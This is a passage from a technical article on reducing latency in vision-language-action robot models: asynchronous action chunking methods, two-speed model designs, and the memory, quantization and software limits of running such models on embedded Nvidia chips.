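In the example, W is 0.88 for action 7, 0.19 for action 16 and almost zero for action 25. The last 25 actions have no counterpart in the old chunk and get no weight.

The model then generates the whole chunk by refining random numbers in five rounds. In each round, RTC estimates the finished chunk, multiplies its difference from the old chunk by W, and calculates backward through the network how to change the numbers to shrink this weighted difference. Image editors use the same technique, called inpainting, to fill a hole in a photograph so that it matches its surroundings. The backward calculation raised the model's inference time from 76 to 97 ms.

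| Actions in the new chunk | How RTC treats them | Observation age when the robot carries them out |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Frozen to the old chunk's values | Already past when the chunk is ready |
| 7–25 | Pulled toward the old chunk, more and more weakly | 120–480 ms |
| 26–31 | Generated freely | 500–600 ms |
| 32–50 | Generated freely | Normally replaced before their turn comes |

The observation age grows from 120 to 600 ms within each cycle and then drops back to 120. In general, it runs from d to d + s − 1 steps. The slowest reaction takes one step longer. If the cupboard door swings open just after the camera takes an image, the next image the model uses comes 25 steps later and its result six steps after that, 620 ms in total. At 1 m/s, the kitchen robot had only 0.45 seconds to respond.

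A watchdog that applies the brakes when the observation is 0.40 seconds old would stop this robot in every cycle. If the robot carried out only 13 actions per chunk, the observation age would stay below that limit and the slowest reaction would take 380 ms, but the computer would spend 46% of its time on inference instead of 24%. The execution horizon can't be shorter than the delay, which is six actions here. At that horizon, inference runs continuously and the slowest reaction takes 240 ms.

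### How real-time chunking performed

Black and colleagues first tested RTC on 12 tasks in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator. The tasks involve throwing, catching and balancing, and the policy controls forces, so the simulated machine can't simply hold its position while it waits. The researchers added random errors to the actions and simulated delays of zero to four steps, with chunks of only eight actions. They ran 2,048 trials for each data point. RTC tolerated delay best. Temporal ensembling did poorly even with no delay, which suggests that these tasks often have several good solutions whose average is bad.

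In the real-world tests, π0.5 controlled a two-armed robot that had to light a candle with a match, plug in a network cable, make a bed, fold a shirt, fold a batch of laundry and put dishes in a sink. The researchers ran 480 episodes over 28 hours of robot time and added delays of 100 and 200 ms to imitate a larger model or a distant server. They measured throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time it took.

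RTC had the highest throughput at every delay, though its lead was statistically significant only with the injected delays. Its throughput didn't fall as the delay grew, while synchronous execution's fell steadily. Temporal ensembling could not run with the injected delays because the arms swung back and forth so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop. RTC also finished tasks sooner than synchronous execution even with the pauses subtracted, probably because it made fewer mistakes and retried less. The clearest difference in final scores was in the match-lighting task, where the robot could not strike the match a second time.

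These results are strong evidence that RTC removes pauses without adding jerks. They are weaker evidence about reaction time, because in all six tasks most objects stay still until the robot touches them. An image that is 300 ms old still shows the plug or the pillow in the right place.

### Training the model for the delay

Real-time chunking (RTC) compensates for a model's slowness, but it also adds computing time while the robot is running. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) moves that extra work into training. The model is given the first few actions of a recorded chunk and learns to generate only the rest. The number of given actions varies at random from zero to ten, which covers delays of up to 200 ms at 50 commands a second. The trained model can then continue an old chunk without any backward calculation.

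In Kinetix, this version did better than the original at delays of two steps or more, and very slightly worse at zero or one. On a real robot that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, the two versions had about the same success rate and speed, but the new one reduced the average delay from 135 to 108 ms. The new version uses only the frozen actions, not the weighted overlap, and its builders have to guess the likely delays before training. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) restores part of the overlap by training with an additional window of old actions that influence the new chunk without determining it.

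Training can also address a mismatch between how a model learns chunks and how a robot executes them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, point out that a model normally learns chunks as a whole, but under asynchronous execution the robot never carries out the beginning of a chunk as planned. They leave beginnings of random length out of the training objective, so the model learns to produce a useful remainder when the robot has begun with different actions. This adds no delay when the robot runs.

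### Predicting the moment of execution

Another group of methods gives the model a forecast of the situation in which its actions will start. A robot can forecast its own position easily because it already knows which actions it will carry out during the delay. If each action is a small displacement and q is the robot's position, then

q(t + d) = q(t) + a(t) + a(t + 1) + … + a(t + d − 1)

If the gripper moves 3 mm per step, it will be 18 mm further along after six steps. In *VLASH*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) feed this future position to the model along with the current image. They found that existing VLAs make little use of the position input, so they retrained them on the same image paired with several later positions and the matching actions. Because the image alone no longer determined the right action, the model had to learn to use the position. With VLASH, robots reacted up to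 11.8 times faster than with synchronous execution, and π0.5 could play table-tennis rallies against a person.

VLASH predicts only the robot's state, so the model still works from an old image. *FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that predicts what the camera will show when the new actions start. The network works on the compressed form of the image inside the VLA. It shifts the parts that the robot's movement will displace and fills in what they uncover. The VLA itself is unchanged, and the additions take about 3 ms. Jiang and colleagues tested the method with π0.5 on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for one robot arm.

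| Success on LIBERO with π0.5 | Delay of 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive asynchronous | 89.5% | 82.7% | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| RTC | 89.9% | 83.2% | 77.5% | 73.7% |
| RTC moved into training | 89.4% | 84.0% | 77.9% | 74.0% |
| VLASH | 88.0% | 83.4% | 79.5% | 74.5% |
| FutureRTC | 94.2% | 92.4% | 91.0% | 88.5% |

The FutureRTC paper is the source of this comparison and used its own reimplementations of most of the rival training methods. It also reports that FutureRTC had the highest success rates on a real two-armed robot that stacked plates, folded a towel and hung up cups, with 20 trials per task and delays of about five and ten steps.

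An experiment with SmolVLA shows how much the old image matters. Jiang and colleagues made the model start each chunk from its first action, with no allowance for the delay. With a 20-step delay, it succeeded in 0.7% of trials. Correcting the robot's position raised this to 5.8%, and predicting the image as well raised it to 67.5%.

FutureRTC assumes that the robot's own movement causes most of the change in the image. This is reasonable when a robot stacks plates on a table where little else moves. In the shared kitchen, however, the old image and the planned actions don't show that a person is about to open the dishwasher.

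### Small, fast correctors

A robot can also respond to new images between two runs of the large model if a much smaller network adjusts the actions. A2C2, which Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) describe in *Leave No Observation Behind*, runs such a corrector at every control step:

executed action = action from the chunk + correction

The corrector receives the newest observation, the planned action and the action's place in the chunk, which indicates how old the plan is. It trains on the same demonstrations as the large model, learning to predict the difference between what the human demonstrator did at each moment and what the large model would have done from an older image. The corrector for SmolVLA, which has 450 million parameters, had 32 million. It raised the success rate from 64.4% to 84.2% on the part of LIBERO that tests spatial reasoning, with a delay of ten steps and 40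 actions executed per chunk. It helped even with no delay, because the later actions in a long chunk are still based on an old image.

Demonstrations limit how good such a corrector can become. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) presents Real-Time EXPO-FT, a method that improves the corrector by trial and error. While the robot moves, the VLA generates several candidate chunks. When they are ready, a small network edits each one, within fixed limits, to fit the newest image. A third network, trained to estimate how likely each chunk is to lead to success, then selects the best of the edited and unedited chunks.

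Dong and colleagues tried this on four tasks with moving objects: balancing a ball on a plate, kicking a ball past a moving defender, picking up a block from a turning plate, and taking an object from another arm that moved at random. In every task except the block pickup, they added 100 ms to the natural delay of 67 ms. They allowed each learning method at most ten minutes of practice on the robot and ran 30 trials per task.

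| Method | Average success over four tasks |
|---|---|
| Small policy without a VLA, trained by trial and error | 15% |
| VLA trained on demonstrations | 42% |
| The same with RTC moved into training | 60% |
| The same with RTC and trial-and-error practice | 83% |
| Real-Time EXPO-FT | 97% |

RTC and practice therefore account for most of the jump from 42% to 97%, and the fast edits for the last 14 points. The small policy's low score shows that speed alone isn't enough after so little practice. Every task also needed its own automatic test of success, and some needed a person to reset the scene. Unlike A2C2, the method makes its edits once per chunk, so if something changes while the robot is carrying out an edited chunk, it can't respond until the next one.

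### A comparison at equal delays

Most developers tested their methods with different models, tasks and delays. Agouzoul implemented four of these methods (RTC, a training-time version of RTC, VLASH and A2C2) in common software and compared them at the same delays. In Kinetix, with chunks of 16 actions and a delay of eight steps, A2C2 solved more than 90% of the tasks, while naive asynchronous execution solved fewer than 40%. With chunks of 30 actions and long delays, RTC was hardly better than the naive method.

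The order changed on LIBERO, where Agouzoul used SmolVLA and ran ten trials on each of 40 tasks at every delay. The success rates below are approximate.

| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Naive asynchronous | 61% | 10–12% |
| RTC | 75% | 20% |
| RTC moved into training, for delays up to 4 steps | 57% | 33% |
| VLASH, for delays up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

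RTC was the best choice at delays of up to two steps, and A2C2 at four or more. A2C2 has an advantage because it alone uses new images while a chunk is running. The result for VLASH is too favorable because Agouzoul supplied the robot's true future position from recorded data, whereas a real robot would have to estimate it. Agouzoul could not calculate that position from the actions because LIBERO uses different formats for actions and measured positions.

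RTC also added 64.5 ms to the 405 ms that SmolVLA needed per chunk, while moving RTC into training added no time. One run of the A2C2 corrector took 7.3 ms, which fits into a 20 ms step, but running it 50 times per chunk increased total computation by three quarters.

Jiang and colleagues also tested SmolVLA on LIBERO with a delay of 20 steps, but their success rates were 56% for the naive method and 59% for RTC, compared with Agouzoul's 10–12% and 20%. The set-ups differed in several ways, including how many actions the simulated robot carried out per chunk, which was 25 in one study and all 50 in the other. The success rate at a given delay therefore depends on the whole configuration, and neither set of figures measures RTC alone. Agouzoul also used no physical robots and kept each delay constant, so the comparison doesn't cover delays that vary from one inference to the next.

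### Two models at two speeds

In the methods so far, a large model generates the actions and other software adapts them. Two-speed designs instead use a small, fast model to generate the actions, while a large, slow one interprets the scene and the instruction. A well-known example is Helix, which the company Figure built for its humanoids. According to the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), its large vision-language model runs seven to nine times a second and passes a list of numbers to the small model, which issues 200 commands a second. Each list therefore guides 22 to 29 commands. The two models learn during training to use these numbers, which have no fixed meaning in words, to convey what the robot should do.

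In other systems, the slow model's output is something a person could understand. In *Ground Slow, Move Fast*, a navigation system that the same survey describes, a planner marks a target point in the camera image twice a second. A faster policy uses the point to plan a path 30 times a second, and a conventional controller follows the path.

This division works well when the fast model can handle a change by itself. If someone nudges the cup that the kitchen robot is reaching for, a fast policy with its own camera input can follow the cup without waiting for the large model. But if the person replaces the cup with a similar one, only the large model may be able to tell that it is the wrong cup. If a large model runs eight times a second, starting each run when the last one ends, a change that happens just after it takes in an image can take up to 250 ms to reach the fast policy. With a planner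 that runs twice a second, the delay can be as long as one second.

Between updates from the slow model, the fast policy acts on an outdated goal. *UniFS* (2026) puts typical rates at 1–5 Hz for the slow model and 20–50 Hz for the fast one. It notes that a large gap between the rates lets the fast model drift from what the scene now requires, but a small gap saves little computation. A system's advertised rate can hide this gap. *When to Ask for Help* (2026) notes that the system Fast-in-Slow has a control rate of 21.9 Hz but refreshes its slow part only every fourth step, about 5.5 times a second.

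Recent designers pay more attention to the age of the slow model's output. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) observes that developers usually train and run the two models in step and rarely specify the interface between them. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) runs the two independently. The slow part updates its interpretation three to five times a second, and the fast part makes a new plan at every control step from the last finished interpretation. *Leap-VLA* (2026) splits one VLA into a slow and a fast half. The fast half receives the measured age of the slow half's result, so it can learn to rely less on old information. By contrast, the fast part of Fast-in-Slow uses the latest result regardless of its age.

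### Smooth motion and noticing a change

A robot can move smoothly without having detected that the cupboard door is open. Every method that ties a new chunk to the old one favors agreement with a plan made before the door moved. In the RTC example, six actions are fixed and the next few are pulled strongly toward the old path, even though the new image may show that this path is blocked. *FASTER* (2026), which presents a way to generate the most urgent actions first, argues that work on real-time VLAs has focused on smooth transitions and often overlooked reaction.

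Training can make the problem worse. Successive actions in a recording resemble each other, so a model that receives the committed actions can predict the next ones fairly well by continuing the pattern. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), which presents a VLA with 4.7 billion parameters, warns that such a model may copy its earlier actions instead of using the camera images and the instruction. In its VLA, only the actions right after the committed ones can draw on them, so later actions have to rely on other inputs, above all the images.

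More frequent planning doesn't guarantee a reaction either. Li and colleagues had a robot arm pick a cube from a conveyor belt using variants of π0.5. One variant barely moved the arm during the first steps of each chunk. When it planned more often, it received almost the same image each time and predicted the same slow start, so the arm never got past it. They also tried ending a chunk early when the model's predictions were uncertain, but this never beat the best fixed horizon. The predictions can have low uncertainty just before the object moves away.

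In the same experiments, lower latency alone did not help. RTC did as well as FASTER despite its higher latency, and the best method kept successive chunks continuous, so smoothness does matter for completing the task. But the belt moved at a steady 2.5 or 5 cm/s, and a policy can learn to meet the cube at those speeds without reacting to anything unexpected. Table tennis and Dong and colleagues' tests with a randomly moving arm are better evidence of reaction, though only for the kinds of movement in those tasks. Li and colleagues ran just 15 to 20 trials per setting on the real robot, so their smaller differences may be due to chance.

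None of these methods limits how long a robot can take to change its movement after the scene changes. Gao and colleagues write in *Physical AI* that a robot that computes while it acts also needs a way to decide when new observations should replace an earlier plan. Most asynchronous systems have no such rule. *React When You Need To* (2026) notes that they typically run inference continuously or at a preset rate, regardless of what is happening in the scene.

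Li and colleagues recommend reporting the observation age alongside the success rate. The observation age determines the earliest moment a robot could respond, but builders need a separate test to find out whether it does. A builder could run the kitchen robot twice from the same starting point with the same random numbers, open the cupboard door in only one run, and measure when the commands begin to differ. In the RTC example, a policy that recognized the open door in the first image showing it would change its commands 120 to 620 ms after the door opened, depending on when the last image was taken. If the commands still matched after 620 ms, the model would have received an image of the open door and carried on with its plan.

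## Running a large model on an embedded chip

During each inference, the chip moves the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, from memory to the processor, which uses them to turn camera images into actions. Three properties of the chip limit the size and speed of the models it can run. Memory capacity, in gigabytes (GB), determines whether a model fits. Memory bandwidth, in GB per second, determines how fast the parameters reach the processor. Arithmetic speed, in operations per second, determines how fast the processor can use them.

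Most models store each parameter in 2 bytes (16 bits), so 2.7 billion parameters take up 5.4 GB. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a high-end embedded module, has 128 GB of memory. The smaller Jetson Orin Nano, for which *Aero-VPA* (2026) presents a drone controller, has only 8 GB, and the drone's other programs need some of it. In *On-Device Robotic Planning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) put the usable memory of a 16 GB module at 10 to 12 GB. They also found that a shortage of memory can make a model's decisions worse. When their model wrote out its reasoning before deciding, the module ran short of memory and cut the text off, and the decisions were slightly less accurate than with no reasoning.

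### The roofline rule

A processor can calculate with one batch of numbers while it fetches the next, so the slower of the two activities sets the pace. Engineers call this the roofline rule, after the shape of the graph they draw with it:

T = max(F/P, W/B)

F is the number of operations in a calculation, P is the chip's peak operations per second, W is the number of bytes the chip has to read, and B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. The calculation is compute-bound if F/P is larger than W/B, and memory-bound if W/B is larger.

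The balance point between them is P/B. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists Thor's peak (P) as 258 trillion 16-bit operations per second and its bandwidth (B) as 273 GB per second. Thor can therefore do about 945 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

Whether a VLA reaches that number depends mainly on how many tokens it processes at once. Tokens are the pieces into which a model divides its input, such as a patch of an image or part of a word. Each parameter is used in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. A 16-bit parameter takes up 2 bytes, so processing n tokens involves about 2n/2 = n operations per byte. A layer with such parameters is therefore memory-bound on Thor if it processes fewer than about 945 tokens at once. This estimate leaves out intermediate results and the comparisons between tokens.

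Data centers avoid the memory bandwidth limit by reading the parameters once and applying them to requests from k users, which cuts the reading time per request to W/(kB). The kitchen robot can't benefit in this way because it has one set of cameras and one decision to make, and waiting for more requests would make its observation older. An action expert that works on 50 tokens would need about 19 requests at once before Thor's arithmetic speed, rather than its memory bandwidth, became the limit.

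A robot can use the chip's idle arithmetic units to generate several alternative action chunks from the same observation. According to *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026), the older Jetson Orin can generate about six chunks before the extra arithmetic slows inference, while Thor was still memory-bound at 20 chunks.

### A worked example

π0, the predecessor of π0.5, has three parts. A vision network with 0.4 billion parameters converts the camera images into tokens. A language model with 2.0 billion processes them along with the instruction, and the action expert, with 0.3 billion, runs ten times per inference. With three cameras, the language model receives about 800 tokens. The table applies the roofline rule to this model on Thor, with 2 bytes per parameter and 50 actions per chunk.

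| Part | Runs | Data read | Memory time | Arithmetic time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision network | 1 | 0.8 GB | 2.9 ms | 2.4 ms |
| Language model | 1 | 4.0 GB | 14.7 ms | 12.4 ms |
| Action expert | 10 | 6.0 GB | 22.0 ms | 1.2 ms |
| Total | | 10.8 GB | 39.6 ms | 16 ms |

All three parts are memory-bound, so one inference takes at least 39.6 ms. The action expert has only 11% of the parameters but takes 56% of the time, because the chip has to read its 0.6 GB again at every step. That is far too much data to keep in the small, fast memory inside the processor. On an Orin Nano with its original bandwidth of 68 GB per second, reading the same data would take 159 ms.

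Xu and colleagues measured π0.5, which has similar parts, on Thor. They first ran the model's published software without optional optimizations, then replaced it with a program written for fast inference that also stores each parameter in 4 or 8 bits.

| Part | Calculated minimum for π0, 16 bits | π0.5, published software | π0.5, optimized, 4 and 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision network | 2.9 ms | 163 ms | 5.7 ms |
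| Language model | 14.7 ms | 69 ms | 15.2 ms |
| Action expert, ten steps | 22.0 ms | 168 ms | 19.2 ms |
| Whole inference | 39.6 ms | 405 ms | 44.4 ms |

The columns are only roughly comparable. The optimized program handled two images and ten actions, while the published software handled three image slots, one of them empty, and 50 actions. On equal inputs, the published software took 318 ms.

Most of the difference comes from software. The published version runs the vision network with 32-bit numbers, for which Thor's peak is only 8.1 trillion operations per second. Processing three images takes about 0.66 trillion operations, so the vision network alone takes at least 81 ms. The published version also starts about 13,000 small GPU programs per inference, and each start takes time. Compiling the model, which means translating it into a form the GPU can run with few interruptions, reduced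 the number of programs to 15 and the inference time to 128 ms. The specialized program took 72.8 ms with 16-bit numbers, less than twice the calculated minimum. Storing the parameters in fewer bits reduced this to 44.4 ms.

These differences determine whether the kitchen robot can rely on the model to stop for the cupboard door. Camera and motor delays like those on Wu and colleagues' robot add 66 ms, and if the door opens just after the camera takes an image, the robot must wait for two inferences. With the published software, it would need up to 876 ms, about twice the 450 ms it has at 1 m/s. With the optimized version, it would need 155 ms, provided that it starts using each new result immediately.

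### What VLA-Perf predicts

*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) uses the roofline rule to compare models and chips without building anything. The researchers work at Nvidia, which makes all the chips they compared. Their program, VLA-Perf, applies the rule to each operation in a model and adds up the times. It also counts intermediate results, so it predicts 52.6 ms for π0 on Thor, compared with the simple estimate of 39.6 ms.

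They checked VLA-Perf against a version of π0 that other researchers had tuned for the RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card.

| Cameras | Predicted | Measured | Share of the predicted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7 ms | 20.0 ms | 73% |
| 2 | 22.5 ms | 27.3 ms | 82% |
| 3 | 30.4 ms | 36.8 ms | 83% |

So the predictions are best cases that careful programmers can come close to, but the check covers only one model on one desktop card. For Thor, VLA-Perf assumes an arithmetic speed of 400 trillion operations per second, well above the 258 trillion that Xu and colleagues list. π0 would be memory-bound on Thor with either figure, so the choice makes little difference here.

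Larger versions of the same design are slower roughly in proportion to their size. VLA-Perf predicts 19 inferences a second for π0 on Thor, 3.9 for a hypothetical version with 9.1 billion parameters and 2.1 for one with 16.7 billion. A version with 81 billion would not fit on Thor, but the B100, a data-center chip with about 30 times Thor's bandwidth, could run it almost ten times a second.

The number of refinement steps affects inference time much more than the number of actions does. On the B100, going from 10 to 50 steps makes inference take 2.15 times as long, while going from 50 to 250 actions adds only 11%, because extra actions use the same parameters, which the chip has to read anyway. Halving the ten steps on Thor would reduce the predicted time from 52.6 ms to about 39.5 ms. A model that generated a chunk of 50 actions for 14 joints one number at a time would need 700 passes, which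 would take about 328 ms on the B100, compared with 3.2 ms for π0.

A chip with faster arithmetic can still run a model more slowly if its memory is slower. VLA-Perf lists Thor's arithmetic speed as more than twice that of the RTX 4090, but predicts a latency of 52.6 ms on Thor and 31.1 ms on the RTX 4090, a desktop card whose memory is almost four times as fast. Thor uses a type of memory that saves power but has lower bandwidth.

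A model that uses past images could also exceed an embedded module's limits. If π0 used 1,000 earlier moments, it would need to store another 13 GB of intermediate results, and Thor would slow to 1.3 inferences a second. With 10,000 moments, the model would no longer fit in Thor's 128 GB of memory.

### Where the time goes

Measurements confirm that generating the actions usually takes longest. *Characterizing VLA Models* (Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan, 2026) found that this stage took up to 75% of the running time for a model with about 7 billion parameters on Orin and Thor. Xu and colleagues timed 18 VLAs on Thor, one of them with two ways of generating actions, and found that action generation was the longest stage in 14 of the 19 cases.

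Four of the five exceptions are models that generate all their actions in one pass. In these models, the language part tends to take the most time because it processes hundreds of tokens at once. *Beyond LLM Serving* found that on an RTX 4090, π0.5 spent 58% of its GPU time on memory-bound work, while OpenVLA-OFT, which predicts its actions in parallel, spent 84% on compute-bound work. Faster memory would therefore help π0.5 far more than OpenVLA-OFT.

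Preparing and starting the GPU's work can take longer than the work itself. In *LoopQ*, Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) ran the official version of π0.5 on an H100, a data-center GPU. Each inference took 130.5 ms, but the GPU was working for only 59.4 ms of that. Preparing and starting its work took up the rest. The action expert accounted for 63% of the GPU time, but only about a quarter of its share was spent multiplying by its parameters. The roofline rule describes those multiplications well, but it is a poor guide to the many small steps between them.

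Speeding up the GPU's work also increases the share of inference time taken by the steps before it. GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, uses the CPU to resize its images and prepare its instruction. In Xu and colleagues' tests, these steps took 12% of inference time at first and 39% once they had optimized the GPU's part. A third of the preparation time was spent waking CPU cores that had gone to sleep while the GPU was working.

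### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantization stores parameters with fewer bits. In its simplest form, a program picks a step size s for a group of parameters, divides each parameter w by s, and rounds to a whole number q:

q = round(w/s), and later w ≈ s × q

With a step size of s = 0.05, the parameters 0.21, −0.07 and 0.35 become 4, −1 and 7, which fit into 4 bits each. The chip converts them back to 0.20, −0.05 and 0.35. With 4 bits per parameter instead of 16, π0 would take up about 1.4 GB, and the minimum reading time on Thor would drop from 39.6 to about 10 ms. These figures ignore the space for the step sizes.

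Actual speedups are smaller and depend on the software. In Xu and colleagues' tests, 8-bit parameters reduced the time for π0.5 from 72.8 to 47.9 ms, and using 4 bits for part of the language model saved only another 3.5 ms. Bukhari and colleagues found that quantized versions of π0.5 on the H100 needed two to three times less memory but ran more slowly than the 16-bit model. On Thor, every 4-bit version was slower, by a factor of up to 1.9.

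The two studies quantized different parts of the model. Bukhari and colleagues followed the usual practice of compressing the vision and language parts and left the action expert at 16 bits. On the H100, arithmetic mostly limits the speed of the compressed parts, so reading fewer bytes hardly helps. Even if those parts had taken no time, inference would have been only 1.09 times faster. Xu and colleagues also compressed the action expert and used number formats that Thor's circuits can multiply directly. Without such circuits or suitable software, a chip has to convert the compressed numbers back before it can use them. In one of Bukhari and colleagues' comparisons, the same 4-bit file was 1.12 or 6.8 times slower than the 16-bit model, depending only on the GPU program that ran it.

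Quantization can also change how well a robot does its task. Bukhari and colleagues tested this in more than 180,000 simulated episodes. With 4 or more bits per parameter, most models did as well as they had before quantization on LIBERO, where they succeed more than 90% of the time. On a harder version, with changed lighting, camera angles and object positions, some of the same models lost 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points. Plain rounding did as well as two methods designed for VLAs. With 3 bits, one of those methods reduced success on LIBERO's longest tasks from 93.8% to 87.0%, because small errors in the actions built up over as many as 520 steps.

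Quantizing a model's intermediate results as well as its parameters is riskier than quantizing the parameters alone. In *VLAQuantBench* (2026), π0.5 succeeded about as often with 4-bit parameters as without quantization, but it failed in every episode when plain rounding reduced its intermediate results to 4 bits too. OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate fell from 97% to 29% even when both were quantized to 8 bits, although 8-bit parameters alone did no harm.

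Better methods can avoid this collapse. *FoldQuantVLA* (2026) reports 97.8% success for π0.5 on LIBERO with 4 bits for parameters and intermediate results in most layers and 8 bits in the rest. On desktop graphics cards, its 4-bit versions ran 1.25 to 1.52 times faster than optimized unquantized versions. Tests on physical robots have been less favorable. In *Q-WAM* (2026), models that predict future video along with the actions trailed their 16-bit versions by 7 to 9 points after 4-bit quantization.

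The layers closest to the motors can be especially sensitive to quantization. In *Lite VLA*, Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran a small model on a Raspberry Pi 4 to drive a wheeled robot. Storing most of the model in 4 bits made it about nine times faster. Quantizing the output layer as well made it slightly faster still, but the driving commands became unstable. Even the stable version was far too slow for the robot to react to changes around it. The paper gives conflicting figures of 11 seconds and two minutes per inference.

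### Smaller models and fewer steps

A smaller model has fewer bytes to read, but it isn't always faster. With the published software on Thor, SmolVLA, which has 0.45 billion parameters, took 191 ms, while GR00T N1.7, which has about seven times as many, took 119 ms. Across the 18 models that Xu and colleagues tested, size explained only 9% of the variation in inference time. Those models also differ in how they generate actions and in how well their software runs, whereas VLA-Perf enlarged one design and kept the number of steps the same, so the two results are compatible.

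A small model runs faster than a large one when their software is equally good. After compilation, SmolVLA took 66 ms and π0.5 took 157 ms. SmolVLA has about a ninth of the parameters but was only 2.4 times faster, because it too has to refine its actions over several steps.

The steps themselves are often an easier target. Xu and colleagues varied their number and found that the inference time followed a straight line:

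T = a + bN

N is the number of steps, b is the time per step, and a is the time for everything else. For the compiled π0.5, a was 91 ms and b was 6.5 ms, so cutting the steps from ten to two would save 52 ms, about a third of the total. In the fastest version, a step takes 1.9 ms, and the same change would save about 15 ms. InternVLA-A1.5 needed 107 ms per step with its published software, so it would save far more time. These measurements don't cover the quality of the actions, which can drop if the model stops refining them too early.

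Models that write out text before they act can save even more time. VLA-0 writes its actions as 208 pieces of text, one after another, and took 6.3 seconds per inference on Thor. DeepThinkVLA took 2.4 seconds with written reasoning and 0.14 seconds without it. Xu and colleagues point out that before removing the reasoning, someone would have to test whether DeepThinkVLA still succeeds at its tasks without it.

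### Fewer image tokens and reused results

Most of the tokens in a VLA come from images, and many of them show a plain wall or countertop. Dropping some of them reduces the arithmetic but not the number of parameters the chip has to read. By the roofline rule, cutting the tokens from 800 to 240 would save almost no time in the language model on Thor, because 800 is already below the balance point of 945. On Jetson Orin, with a balance point of about 208, the same cut could make the language model more than three times as fast. Existing software doesn't reach these ideal times, so fewer tokens can help on Thor as well. In Xu and colleagues' optimized 16-bit version of π0.5, each camera image added 12.6 ms.

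Dropping tokens from a model that was trained with all of them can make its movements rougher. *From Inference Efficiency to Embodied Efficiency* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with π0.5 in simulation by measuring jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes. Dropping 12% of the image tokens doubled the jerk score, and dropping 78% raised it to 3.75 times its original value. Because the score is based on squared jerk, the second figure corresponds to roughly 1.9 times the usual jerk.

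A robot can also save computation by reusing earlier results. Lee and colleagues built robots that use a 4-billion-parameter model as a high-level planner on a 16 GB Jetson Orin NX. A full round of written reasoning took about 44 seconds, but the right decision often stays the same from one image to the next, for example while the robot drives down a corridor. Their system, REIS, first compares the new image with the last one, which takes about 0.2 seconds. If the scene has changed, it checks whether the current plan still applies, which takes another 0.4 seconds. It starts a full round of reasoning only if it can't confirm that the plan still applies.

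| Task on a real robot | Speed before | Speed with REIS | Accuracy before | Accuracy with REIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.28 cm/s | 7.66 cm/s | 68.0% | 64.1% |
| Moving objects | 0.71 cm/s | 1.67 cm/s | 76.0% | 72.9% |

With REIS, the navigating robot covered a meter in about 13 seconds instead of six minutes, but accuracy fell in both tasks. Wrongly keeping the old plan matters little in an empty corridor, but it could be serious in the shared kitchen if the system classifies a person stepping into the robot's path as an unimportant change.

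### A model family designed for its chip

XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, combined several of these methods. Its *TuringPAI* (November 2026) describes a family of models designed for Orin-X, the Nvidia chip in many XPeng cars. The models share a core of only 0.65 billion parameters, 0.5 billion of them in the language model. One version of the core steers cars and another controls robot arms. XPeng also trained the core to imitate the outputs of a larger model, a method called distillation.

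The driving version receives four successive images from each of seven cameras and plans the car's path for the next six seconds. To limit the number of tokens, its vision network first condenses each area of 32 × 32 pixels into one token, where a standard network would use four. It then compresses the tokens from all four moments into a set about 7.5% as large, and passes only this set to the language model.

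The model learned to drive with the reduced set of tokens, unlike the π0.5 in Li and colleagues' test. Its path-prediction errors stayed within 1.2% of those of a version that used all tokens. In XPeng's own simulator, a collision detector flagged 0.263% of the images, compared with 0.258% for the full version.

XPeng also wrote its own software to run the model on the chip. The table compares it with an older version of TensorRT, Nvidia's standard software for this purpose. A similarity of 1 means the outputs point in the same direction as those of the original 32-bit model.

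| Software and number formats | Time for vision and language | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| TensorRT, 32 bits | 344 ms | 1.000 |
| TensorRT, 32 and 8 bits | 257 ms | 0.968 |
| TensorRT, 16 bits | 180 ms | 0.679 |
| XPeng, mostly 16 and 8 bits | 70 ms | 0.998 |

The 16-bit TensorRT version was almost twice as fast as the 32-bit one, but its outputs were useless. XPeng's software uses a different 16-bit format, which covers a wider range of values, and keeps 32 bits for the most sensitive calculations. XPeng also simulated rounding during training so that the model's parameters could adapt to it.

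In the car, the system produces 12 paths a second, one every 83 ms. At 50 km/h, the car moves 1.2 m between paths. The 70 ms figure excludes preparing the images, running the first part of the vision network and calculating the path itself. Some of these steps can overlap with the previous inference, so a path may be based on images more than 83 ms old. XPeng ran its driving tests with the original software on other computers, so the main evidence that the faster version on the chip drives equally well is that its outputs are similar to the original's.

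On the same chip, XPeng's version for robot arms took 168 ms for the stages XPeng timed, and π0.5 took 422 ms. Both succeeded in about 97% of LIBERO episodes. Most of the difference in time comes from the smaller language model, which took 61 ms instead of 221 ms. The action expert still took 80 ms for its ten steps. LIBERO is so easy for most current VLAs that it doesn't show what a model loses when it is shrunk to this size, and XPeng did not report tests on a real arm.

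### Why a faster inference may not mean faster work

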